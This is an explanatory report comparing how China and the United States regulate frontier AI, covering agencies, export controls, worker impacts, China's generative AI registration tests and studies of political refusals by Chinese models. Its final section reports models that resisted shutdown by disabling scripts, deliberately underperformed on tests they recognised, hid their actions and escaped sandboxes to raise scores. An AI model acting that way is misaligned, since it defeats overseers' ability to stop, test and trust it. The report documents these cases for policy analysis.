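# Regulation of frontier AI in China and the United States: state priorities, effects on workers, and who benefits

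## Who makes AI rules in each country, and what each government wants

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the strongest American developers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the main Chinese ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more. The American industry is also much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone, while Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years.

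China requires companies to register public generative AI services and pass safety tests before launch. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation, though several states impose their own requirements. Leaders in both countries say AI will benefit ordinary people, so it matters which of their documents are enforceable.

### China's rule-makers

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of policy and the government carries it out. For the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, the Party's leadership first published its aims in the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, then adopted the plan on 12 March 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

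Party bodies also directly oversee the agencies that regulate AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a 2026 briefing on planned US-China talks on AI safety, maps these links. The most important agency for public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which answers to a Party commission on cyberspace. Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director since 2018, also holds two Party posts, as head of that commission's office and as a deputy chief of propaganda. He therefore oversees AI services and helps manage public opinion. This fits the analysis of the rules in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which found that Chinese regulators classify an AI system's risk mainly by its capacity to shape political discourse, and much less by the harm it might do to an individual's rights.

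The State Council, China's cabinet, issues policy to the provinces and ministries. The CAC handles online content, algorithms and data, and its registration procedure is the main control on generative AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and many technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, oversees investment and computing infrastructure. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical tests that AI services must pass. It also issues an AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency team. The second version, from September 2025, covers cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of human control.

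These bodies often act jointly. For example, MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and others issued a set of opinions on AI in manufacturing, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. The agencies want factories across China to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

No single Chinese agency handles frontier risk. Asia Society finds no Chinese body that both specialises in evaluating the most capable models and has the authority to act on the results. Several research institutes do test models, and some belong to a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the network does not run tests or issue orders. Asia Society describes the system as fragmented by design, with senior officials holding overlapping portfolios so that they check one another.

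### America's rule-makers

The President directs federal agencies through executive orders, but only Congress can pass federal statutes. Congress has mostly declined to pass any on AI, and Levy and Perl found no binding federal AI statute as of early 2026. Congress has also refused to stop the states from passing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a University of Turku comparison of the EU, the United States and China.

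President Trump then tried other approaches. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for preemption, which means federal law would override state law on the same matter. States would keep control over consumer protection and their own purchasing, but could no longer regulate model development.

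Nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025, and California and New York have since imposed binding duties on frontier developers. Courts decide whether such laws survive legal challenges. They also settle questions that Congress has left open, such as whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work without permission. Rights holders had filed more than 70 lawsuits over this by the end of 2025.

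The federal government's main AI testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. Asia Society says CAISI has more of this expertise than any other part of the US government, but CAISI issues no licences and cannot hold back a release. A June 2026 executive order added classified tests of cyber capabilities, which are also voluntary.

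CAISI's position is also fragile. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the new order. The security agencies, above all the National Security Agency, have far more influence in Washington, though they do less of this kind of testing. The briefing calls this mismatch the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both Washington and Beijing.

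### Which documents bind, and whom

In China, laws rank above other kinds of rules. AI entered national law only on 1 January 2026, when an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect. The University of Turku describes the amendment's AI content as general, covering state support for AI research, ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment.

Most of the concrete duties on companies come from the level below, departmental rules, which have titles such as "measures" or "provisions". Levy and Perl count three sets as the core: the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" (the Chinese term for AI-generated or altered media), and the 2023 interim measures for generative AI services, which seven departments wrote together. Regulators can penalise companies that break these rules.

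National standards come next and contain the technical detail. China had more than 50 of them for AI by early 2026. Some are mandatory, while others are formally recommendations but gain force when a regulator uses them to decide whether a service passes.

Opinions, which English-language media often call guidelines, come last. They give citizens no right to sue, but they tell officials what to pursue, and officials do act on them. In December 2025 the Chongqing Municipal Government, which runs a very large municipality in the south-west, responded to the State Council's opinions on AI with *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), an action plan for promoting "AI Plus". It ordered its districts and departments to carry out the plan. The State Council wanted adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027, while Chongqing set itself targets of 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027.

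The five-year plan is harder to classify as law or policy. The legislature adopts it, and China Briefing calls it a binding guide, but UNEP's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development*, an entry in a United Nations legal database, classifies it as policy. The plan's own labels are a better guide, because they mark each of its 20 headline indicators as either "binding" or "anticipatory". In the English text, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the eight binding indicators concern schooling, the environment, grain and energy. Those for unemployment, household income and the size of the digital economy are anticipatory, meaning the government expects them to be met but is not obliged to meet them.

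In the United States the strongest instrument is a statute, and the one that matters most for frontier AI, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, was not written for AI. It lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decide which goods and technology need a licence to leave the country, and change the rules without prior notice or public comment. The department can restrict models as well as chips this way. In 2026 it used export regulations to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, on the ground that adversaries might bypass the model's safeguards. The US government has no general power to approve AI releases, but it can restrict who uses a model if it can frame the matter as an export.

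An executive order binds federal agencies only until a president revokes it. President Biden's 2023 order imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An executive order also cannot cancel a state law on its own; only a federal statute or a court can do that. Voluntary agreements, such as those between CAISI and the laboratories, are weaker still because a company can withdraw without breaking the law.

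The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set out the Trump administration's AI policy, sits near the bottom of this ranking, with legal force similar to that of Chinese government opinions. Workplace Privacy Report's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the plan creates no new laws or mandates and relies on existing powers and voluntary standards. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government.

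### What China's government wants: AI in every industry

The clearest statement of Chinese priorities is AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the whole economy. The State Council (2025) set it out in opinions dated 21 August 2025, which cover science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) coordinates the work, under the Party's leadership.

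Both percentages measure adoption of smart devices and agents. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, household appliances and wearables, but the opinions don't explain how to count them. The opinions also give no figures for wages, jobs or prices, so officials reporting progress under AI Plus have no number to report for workers.

In Chan's reading, Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve manufacturing, medicine, research and public services, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Scarcity also pushes them towards this approach, since Chinese developers have less capital than American ones and cannot freely buy the best chips. The adoption targets support this reading, but the government has not ruled out AGI, since the five-year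 plan includes "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

The plan devotes several chapters to AI and repeats the AI Plus programme. Its wider purpose is technological self-reliance. Spending on research and development is to grow by more than 7% a year, and the core digital industries are to reach 12.5% of national output by 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024. The government also plans to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessment, and to manage AI risks throughout a system's life. The plan pairs development with control throughout, but includes no rule for which takes priority when they conflict.

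### What Washington wants: to stay ahead

Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, counts more than 90 federal actions in the American plan, *Winning the Race*, under three headings: faster innovation, infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The Department of Labor described the goal as "global AI dominance". Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) reported that the administration also wants to sell the full American "stack", from hardware and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance.

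Export controls pursue the same lead by withholding technology from rivals. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January 2026, the bureau gives its aim as maintaining the United States' "technological superiority". The rule itself loosened the controls. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse a licence to send China an Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, or its equivalents. Now it would judge each application on its merits, if the exporter met a list of conditions:

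- American customers must face no delay because of the export.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

*BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, an analysis by the law firm Baker McKenzie, connects the rule to Trump's December 2025 announcement that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The government appears to collect this share through a 25% tariff, due when the chips enter the United States on their way abroad.

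Ten months later the bureau issued an interim final rule that tightened a different part of the system, chip sales to third-party data centres in other countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule extends licensing to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. It is meant to stop Chinese customers from renting computing power there remotely, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*).

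### Four channels of gain

AI can benefit people through four channels: wages and jobs, ownership of the companies that profit, taxes and transfers, and lower prices and wider access to useful services. It helps to consider these separately because a person can gain through one and lose through another. For example, a translator who loses work to a chatbot may still get free medical advice from it.

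**Wages and jobs.** In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council commits to using AI to create jobs, supporting skills training and steering innovation towards fields that employ many people. It wants AI agents used first in dangerous work and in jobs that employers struggle to fill. Under the more detailed five-year plan, the government aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, raise pay in line with productivity, track AI's effect on employment through a new survey, and retrain those who must change jobs. It also intends to raise households' share of national income and give more weight to pay from work. That second aim comes close to a promise about the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. In a separate employment plan, summarised in policycn's *15th 5-year plan for employment priority strategy*, the State Council blames the country's job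 problems chiefly on a mismatch between the workers available and the work on offer. Retraining is the natural remedy for a mismatch, but it would do much less about a general fall in demand for labour.

The American plan also relies on training. The Labor Department calls workers "central" to the administration's policy, and the plan has two sections on preparing them, one for an economy that uses AI and one for building AI infrastructure. Hujber describes a proposed AI Workforce Research Hub that would study the effect on the labour market. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *"America's AI Action Plan" Promises Big Changes Across Industries* (2025) highlights retraining for people at risk of displacement. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) cites lawyers who pointed out that the plan does not address pay, discrimination or the other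 legal questions that arise when employers use AI. The two governments are closer on this issue than their politics would suggest, since both offer to study job losses and retrain people, and neither AI programme gives displaced workers a claim against anyone.

**Ownership.** The five-year plan has a general aim to raise households' income from property, partly through better dividends from listed companies. The only passage on private shareholding in AI Plus encourages firms to use equity and stock options to attract and keep talent, which helps AI engineers and few others. The American plan has no comparable aim.

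**Taxes and transfers.** China's planners intend to redistribute more through tax, social security and payments between regions, supervise high earners more closely and "explore" better taxation of capital gains, though none of these plans is specific to AI. The United States raises public money directly from the AI trade through a 25% levy on chip sales, but the export rule does not earmark the money for workers or households.

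**Prices and access.** AI Plus is most generous in this area, with health assistants for everyone, more equal schooling, AI services for rural areas and cheap computing power. It also backs open-source AI, and Chinese firms have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the top American models are available only through paid subscriptions or metered access, as Chan told the House committee. But the Action Plan also encourages open-source AI and offers start-ups and academics help with computing power.

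### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

The State Council's opinions refer to "enabling all people to share in the benefits of AI development". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying that the H200 policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Even if both statements are sincere, they are poor guides to who gains, partly because such statements are easy to make.

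A broad purpose can also justify opposite actions. For years the US government kept advanced chips from China to protect its lead. In January 2026 it allowed some sales, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In November it tightened access again. There are arguments for each step, but no one could have predicted the next one from the purpose alone.

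Under the January rule, Nvidia gains a market, American buyers keep priority, the Treasury collects money, and approved Chinese customers get chips they could not otherwise have bought. Any gain to American workers would have to come indirectly, through hiring or public spending that the rule does not require.

Policies can also work against their purpose. According to Chan, the chip controls slowed Chinese laboratories in the near term but also pushed China into a crash programme to make its own chips. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025, domestic suppliers held 41%.

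Stated purposes have some value as evidence in China because they show officials what their superiors want. Chongqing's early targets are an example, though the city brought forward the adoption rate, which is the numerical part of AI Plus. A commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, described China's existing tools as effective against misuse and technical failure but less developed for disruption to employment, and called for closer links with civil and labour law in that area.

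A policy can also help people it doesn't name. Beijing supports open-source AI partly to build Chinese projects with international influence, and Chinese companies release open models to win users. Airbnb, in San Francisco, benefits because its customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called the model fast, capable and inexpensive.

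## China's registration of generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot, image generator or similar service to the public in mainland China has to comply with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of July 2023 (full text in AGORA, 2023). The Measures set out duties in general terms, and the tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). The standard, which TC260 developed from its earlier technical document TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025.

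Suppose a company in Shenzhen trains its own language model and wants to launch a chatbot for the general public.

### Who has to register

Article 17 of the Measures requires providers to register any service that has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics or the news clearly fits it.

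The Shenzhen company doesn't have to register while it is only building the model. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. For the same reason, a bank could give its own staff an unregistered model.

The Measures contain no rule on publishing a model's weights. As Article 2 is worded, a company that only releases weights for users abroad is outside the rules, because it provides no service to the mainland public. The rules would cover anyone who used those weights to run a public chatbot in China, or a company that sold the public access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. If a foreign company's service in China breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means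 blocking it.

There are two kinds of registration. A company with its own model needs full registration (备案, often translated as "filing") with the national CAC. An app that calls a model already on the register needs only local registration (登记) with the cyberspace office of its province or city.

### Checking the training data

Under the standard, the company must check a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It must repeat the check after collection and then filter all the data using methods such as keywords, classification models (programs that sort content into categories) and human spot checks.

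An assessor then tests the resulting data. People review at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

"Illegal and unhealthy" mainly refers to 29 risks, ranging from inciting subversion to copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The same filter therefore removes political material along with pornography and personal data. The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 entries, and the assessor must update it at least once a week.

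Other data rules protect the people whose work or information goes into the model. The company needs a licence, a contract or a record of collection for its data, and it may not copy web pages whose owners have blocked automated collection. It also needs consent to use personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

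### Testing the answers

Once the model works, an assessor tests its output. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation | 450 |
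| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers about medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the question bank must contain at least 2,000, so whoever builds it chooses the subjects of the other 870. The builder must also update the bank every month.

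The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and has people judge the model's answers. Software judges the answers to another draw of at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. All risks count equally, so an answer that insults an occupation lowers the model's pass rate as much as one that incites separatism.

A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model could pass this test by refusing every question. A separate test prevents this by using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse the questions in one bank and answer those in the other, which include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. If the assessor draws exactly 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden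 questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

The permitted bank requires a chatbot to discuss China's political system in a way the assessor finds acceptable, so it can't avoid politics altogether.

### What the 90% pass mark means

The pass mark applies to a sample, so chance affects the result. Suppose the company's model answers acceptably 91% of the time, and treat each answer as independent of the others. In a sample of 1,000 questions:

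- The expected number of acceptable answers is 1,000 × 0.91 = 910.
- The standard deviation, a measure of how far the count usually strays from 910, is √(1,000 × 0.91 × 0.09), or about 9.
- The pass mark of 900 is a little more than one standard deviation below 910. By the binomial distribution, the chance of reaching it is about 87.6%.

A model that answers acceptably 89% of the time should fail, but it would pass a single check about 17% of the time. Requiring two checks makes the test stricter. If the draws were independent, this model would pass both about 3% of the time, while a model that answers acceptably 91% of the time would pass both about 77% of the time.

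A more serious problem is that developers may train for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but the model may then do much better on the test than with real users who word things differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that runs voluntary tests, has provided some evidence of this weakness. It reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produced before answering.

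Most of the standard deals with content. Tests for severe risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control, are in other Chinese documents.

### Approval and launch

The company applies through its local cyberspace office. Article 17 requires it to carry out a security assessment and to file details of its algorithm under a procedure the CAC created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. The standard indicates the records an assessor would expect to see, including checks on data sources, rules for the workers who label data, security audits, test results and a plan for handling complaints. Regulators can inspect the service and ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, but they must keep any trade secrets confidential.

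This filing works more like a licence, because a company has to wait for approval before it can launch. A filing usually just informs the government of what a company is doing. The Measures set no deadline for a decision. Sheehan (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that some companies at first waited several months for an answer, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Sheehan adds that enforcement has since become "far more streamlined and reasonable", as regulators learned about the technology from years of meetings with companies.

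After launch, the company must display the model's name and registration number prominently in the app or on its product page. It must also have a process for reassessing safety after an important update.

The register has grown quickly. The latest CAC notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals up to 31 October 2026. Earlier totals are in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

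| Date | Full registrations | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026 the CAC completed 133 full registrations, slightly more than two a day. Three were for services that run on the phone itself, and one was for a service that imitates a human companion. Local registrations more than doubled in ten months, which suggests that many new products are built on models the CAC has already approved.

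These numbers show that registration has not generally kept products off the market. They are weaker evidence of how strict the process is, because the notice does not report how many applications the CAC rejected or companies withdrew.

### How companies and scholars shaped the rules

The CAC published a first draft of the Measures for comment in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The final text was noticeably less strict.

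The largest change was in scope. The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the mainland public, and many companies worried that it would cover their research and internal tools. The final version expressly excludes both. Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun attribute this to public comments and say that it greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model (Duan, Cai and Jin 2023, *平衡与发展*). Han Kun had published its own suggestions during the consultation.

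The final text also set lighter penalties, dropping the draft's fines and its power to end a service permanently, as PwC's Chinese practice noted in August 2023. Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Other laws still allow fines, and later cases over the labelling of AI content show how regulators use them.

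The government also added support for the industry, including promises of shared computing resources and public training data. Cai Peng, a lawyer at Zhong Lun, described the duties in the final version as more restrained and the text as more encouraging to developers. The CAC, whose main concern is online content, had released the draft alone, but it issued the final version with the planning, science and industry ministries, which want the technology to spread.

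Companies had a more direct role in the technical standard, helping to write a test that they must pass. Of the 41 drafting organisations it lists, 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The others are mainly universities, laboratories and state bodies, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no consumer association or trade union to represent the public.

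Two people who praised the system in China Daily may well be right, but they appear to have helped draft the standard and so not to be outside observers. In *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), Shen Juncheng, an employee of MiniMax, commends the government for giving equal weight to development and governance. In April 2026, Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that China's approach keeps pace with technology and leaves room for innovation. The standard's main drafters include people with the same names, and the university is another of its drafting organisations.

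China's approach to AI regulation has a slogan, *xiao, kuai, ling*, which Sheehan translates as "small, fast, flexible". The government issues narrow rules on particular problems, reusing parts of earlier ones, instead of passing one comprehensive AI law. For example, the Interim Measures take their filing procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and their labelling duty from the rules on deep synthesis. Regulators leave many details to standards, which they can revise more easily than a law. China Daily reports that Chinese authorities have written about 20 AI-related rules since June 2025.

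This approach lets the CAC act quickly. It had draft rules for chatbots within months of their becoming popular, and it could correct them after hearing from the industry. The disadvantage is that many decisions of public importance, such as which political questions a chatbot should refuse, end up in technical documents that few people outside the industry read.

### Changes under discussion in 2026

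The Interim Measures are still in force. According to ChinAI, experts have been involved in amending them. ChinAI does not describe the amendments but recommends an interview with Zhang Linghan on the subject.

The government has published much more about its plan to revise a broader regulation, the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, which dates from 2000 and covers websites and apps. The CAC released a new draft on 3 July 2026 and accepted comments until 2 August. The draft has 94 articles and adds a section on "intelligent information services", meaning online services that use AI.

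According to 第一财经's summary, that section of the draft would require companies to label AI-generated content and prohibit them from forcing people to use AI services. Companies also could not use algorithms to disrupt online opinion or escape supervision. The draft also calls for stronger protection of workers whose jobs are directly connected with platforms, and for a better response to major AI safety risks. Regulators would gain new tools, such as a list of seriously untrustworthy companies and the power to stop a service from accepting new users.

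The worker provision is unusual, since the Interim Measures have nothing comparable. As summarised, it covers people who work for or through online platforms, so it would not help an accountant or translator whose employer replaced them with AI.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

The standard requires models to refuse some political questions, and several research teams have examined whether Chinese models refuse more of them than foreign ones do.

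Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models: four American, four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), and two small open-weight models, one from each country. They began with 58 harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and 58 harmful nonpolitical requests of similar severity. Relative to the American models' refusal rate, the Chinese models' rate was 18.4 percentage points higher on the political requests than on the nonpolitical ones.

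That result is weak evidence. With only eight models in the main comparison, labelling four at random as Chinese would produce a gap at least as large about 24% of the time. The gap also depended on the choice of American models, falling to −0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini.

A second experiment avoided the problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. One version might concern Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two invented towns. Some requests supported the government and others opposed it, and some expressed an opinion while others asked for help organising people. The experiment used 216 political requests and 12 on non-political subjects.

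The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. General caution can't explain this, because the same model treated requests about Shanghai differently from requests about Atlanta. Refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it involved criticism, and the models were more likely to refuse even requests about peaceful rallies in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors and also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising.

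DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was not unusually high. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that, from July to September 2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and its newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's refusals were most common on sensitive Chinese topics, such as freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals. But refusals were also most common in this category for a system that the researchers set up to imitate ChatGPT, so this pattern does not by itself prove that Chinese rules caused DeepSeek's refusals.

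*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an audit of how models answer questions about political figures, adds another reason for caution. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. Refusals did not follow the same pattern by language. Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. In some apparent refusals, the model only said it did not know the person.

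The political pattern has at least three possible explanations. Developers may deliberately train models to refuse, or place a filter between the model and the user. Alternatively, the model may have learned the pattern from Chinese text that was already censored, without anyone needing to add a rule. A company may also refuse more than the government wants because a forbidden answer could have far worse consequences for it than an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these causes or show that regulation produced the difference. They also found the China effect in open-weight models, which suggests that a filter on the company's own website does not fully explain it.

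The standard requires companies to remove politically forbidden material from the training data and to test refusals, so the state can influence a model through both. This makes the distinction between training data and deliberate filtering less important, because even if the data explained the entire pattern, the pattern would still be partly a result of policy.

The standard also gives developers a reason to train models to give approved or evasive answers instead of refusing, because a model may refuse no more than 5% of the permitted questions. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models deflected questions more often when users wrote in Chinese. A study that counts only outright refusals would miss such answers.

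### Which parts protect the state and which protect users

Some of the rules clearly benefit users. Companies may not collect unnecessary personal information or illegally keep records that identify a user. They must let users see, correct and delete their data. Under the standard, users must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations, and a menu option for this should take no more than four clicks to reach. Services for children must let parents set time limits. Users can also complain to the company or to a regulator, although the Measures themselves give no right to compensation.

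Other rules mainly protect the state. These include the bans on content that incites subversion or harms the national image, and the large keyword lists that help enforce them. Article 14 requires companies to act against users who use the service illegally, keep records and report the activity to the authorities. Under the standard, companies must also monitor what people type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The privacy protections are therefore much weaker than they appear for users with political complaints.

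Many provisions protect both the public and the government. A ban on terrorist material does, and a ban on false information can too, depending on who decides what is false.

The minimum number of test questions on each subject is a rough measure of priorities. A bank of 2,000 questions could include as few as 140 on other people's rights, which cover subjects such as health, privacy and defamation. With that bank, a model that failed all 140 but answered everything else acceptably would score 93% on average and normally pass. A model that failed only the 400 required questions on socialist core values would score 80% and fail. The test requires even more questions on discrimination, 450, so it protects ordinary people in that area. For privacy and health, users have to rely more on the document checks and on enforcement after launch.

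The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Measures as a whole offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly help the industry, by signalling the government's intentions and coordinating those involved. Sheehan stresses how much work the rules impose on companies. The two views are compatible, since a company can spend months on compliance work that mostly doesn't benefit its users. Zhang's criticism fits the 2023 Measures better than the 2025 standard, which has specific rules on consent, discrimination and opting out of training. Even under the standard, a user who is harmed depends on a regulator deciding to act.

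## China's rules for AI agents and severe risks

Frontier developers most fear that a model will help someone build biological or chemical weapons or make large cyberattacks easy, or that people will lose control of it. Chinese regulators have written about all three dangers in growing detail since 2024, but mostly in guidance. The tests for registering a generative AI service deal mainly with content, and in November 2026 China still had no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

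### Three versions of the Governance Framework

Official thinking on these dangers is easiest to follow in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has updated every September since 2024.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, that it dealt with flaws inside AI systems and harm from the way people use them. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, judged in *AI Safety in China #17* that even this version gave substantial attention to frontier risks.

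Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and was more specific. Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared the two versions in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 now warned that terrorists could use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It proposed that developers keep sensitive data from those fields out of training. It also suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to address loss of control in extreme situations, and said in a new appendix that people should keep the final decision at critical stages.

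The 2025 version was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in one of these can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The only remedy TC260 proposed was to better assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The committee also added a method for grading risks by how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Regulators were supposed to adapt it to their own sectors.

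TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC guided the drafting and has put the full text on its website. The framework has separate sections on agents, "embodied" AI such as robots, and the threat to cybersecurity, as well as an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

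The new version describes behaviour that developers had already reported. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

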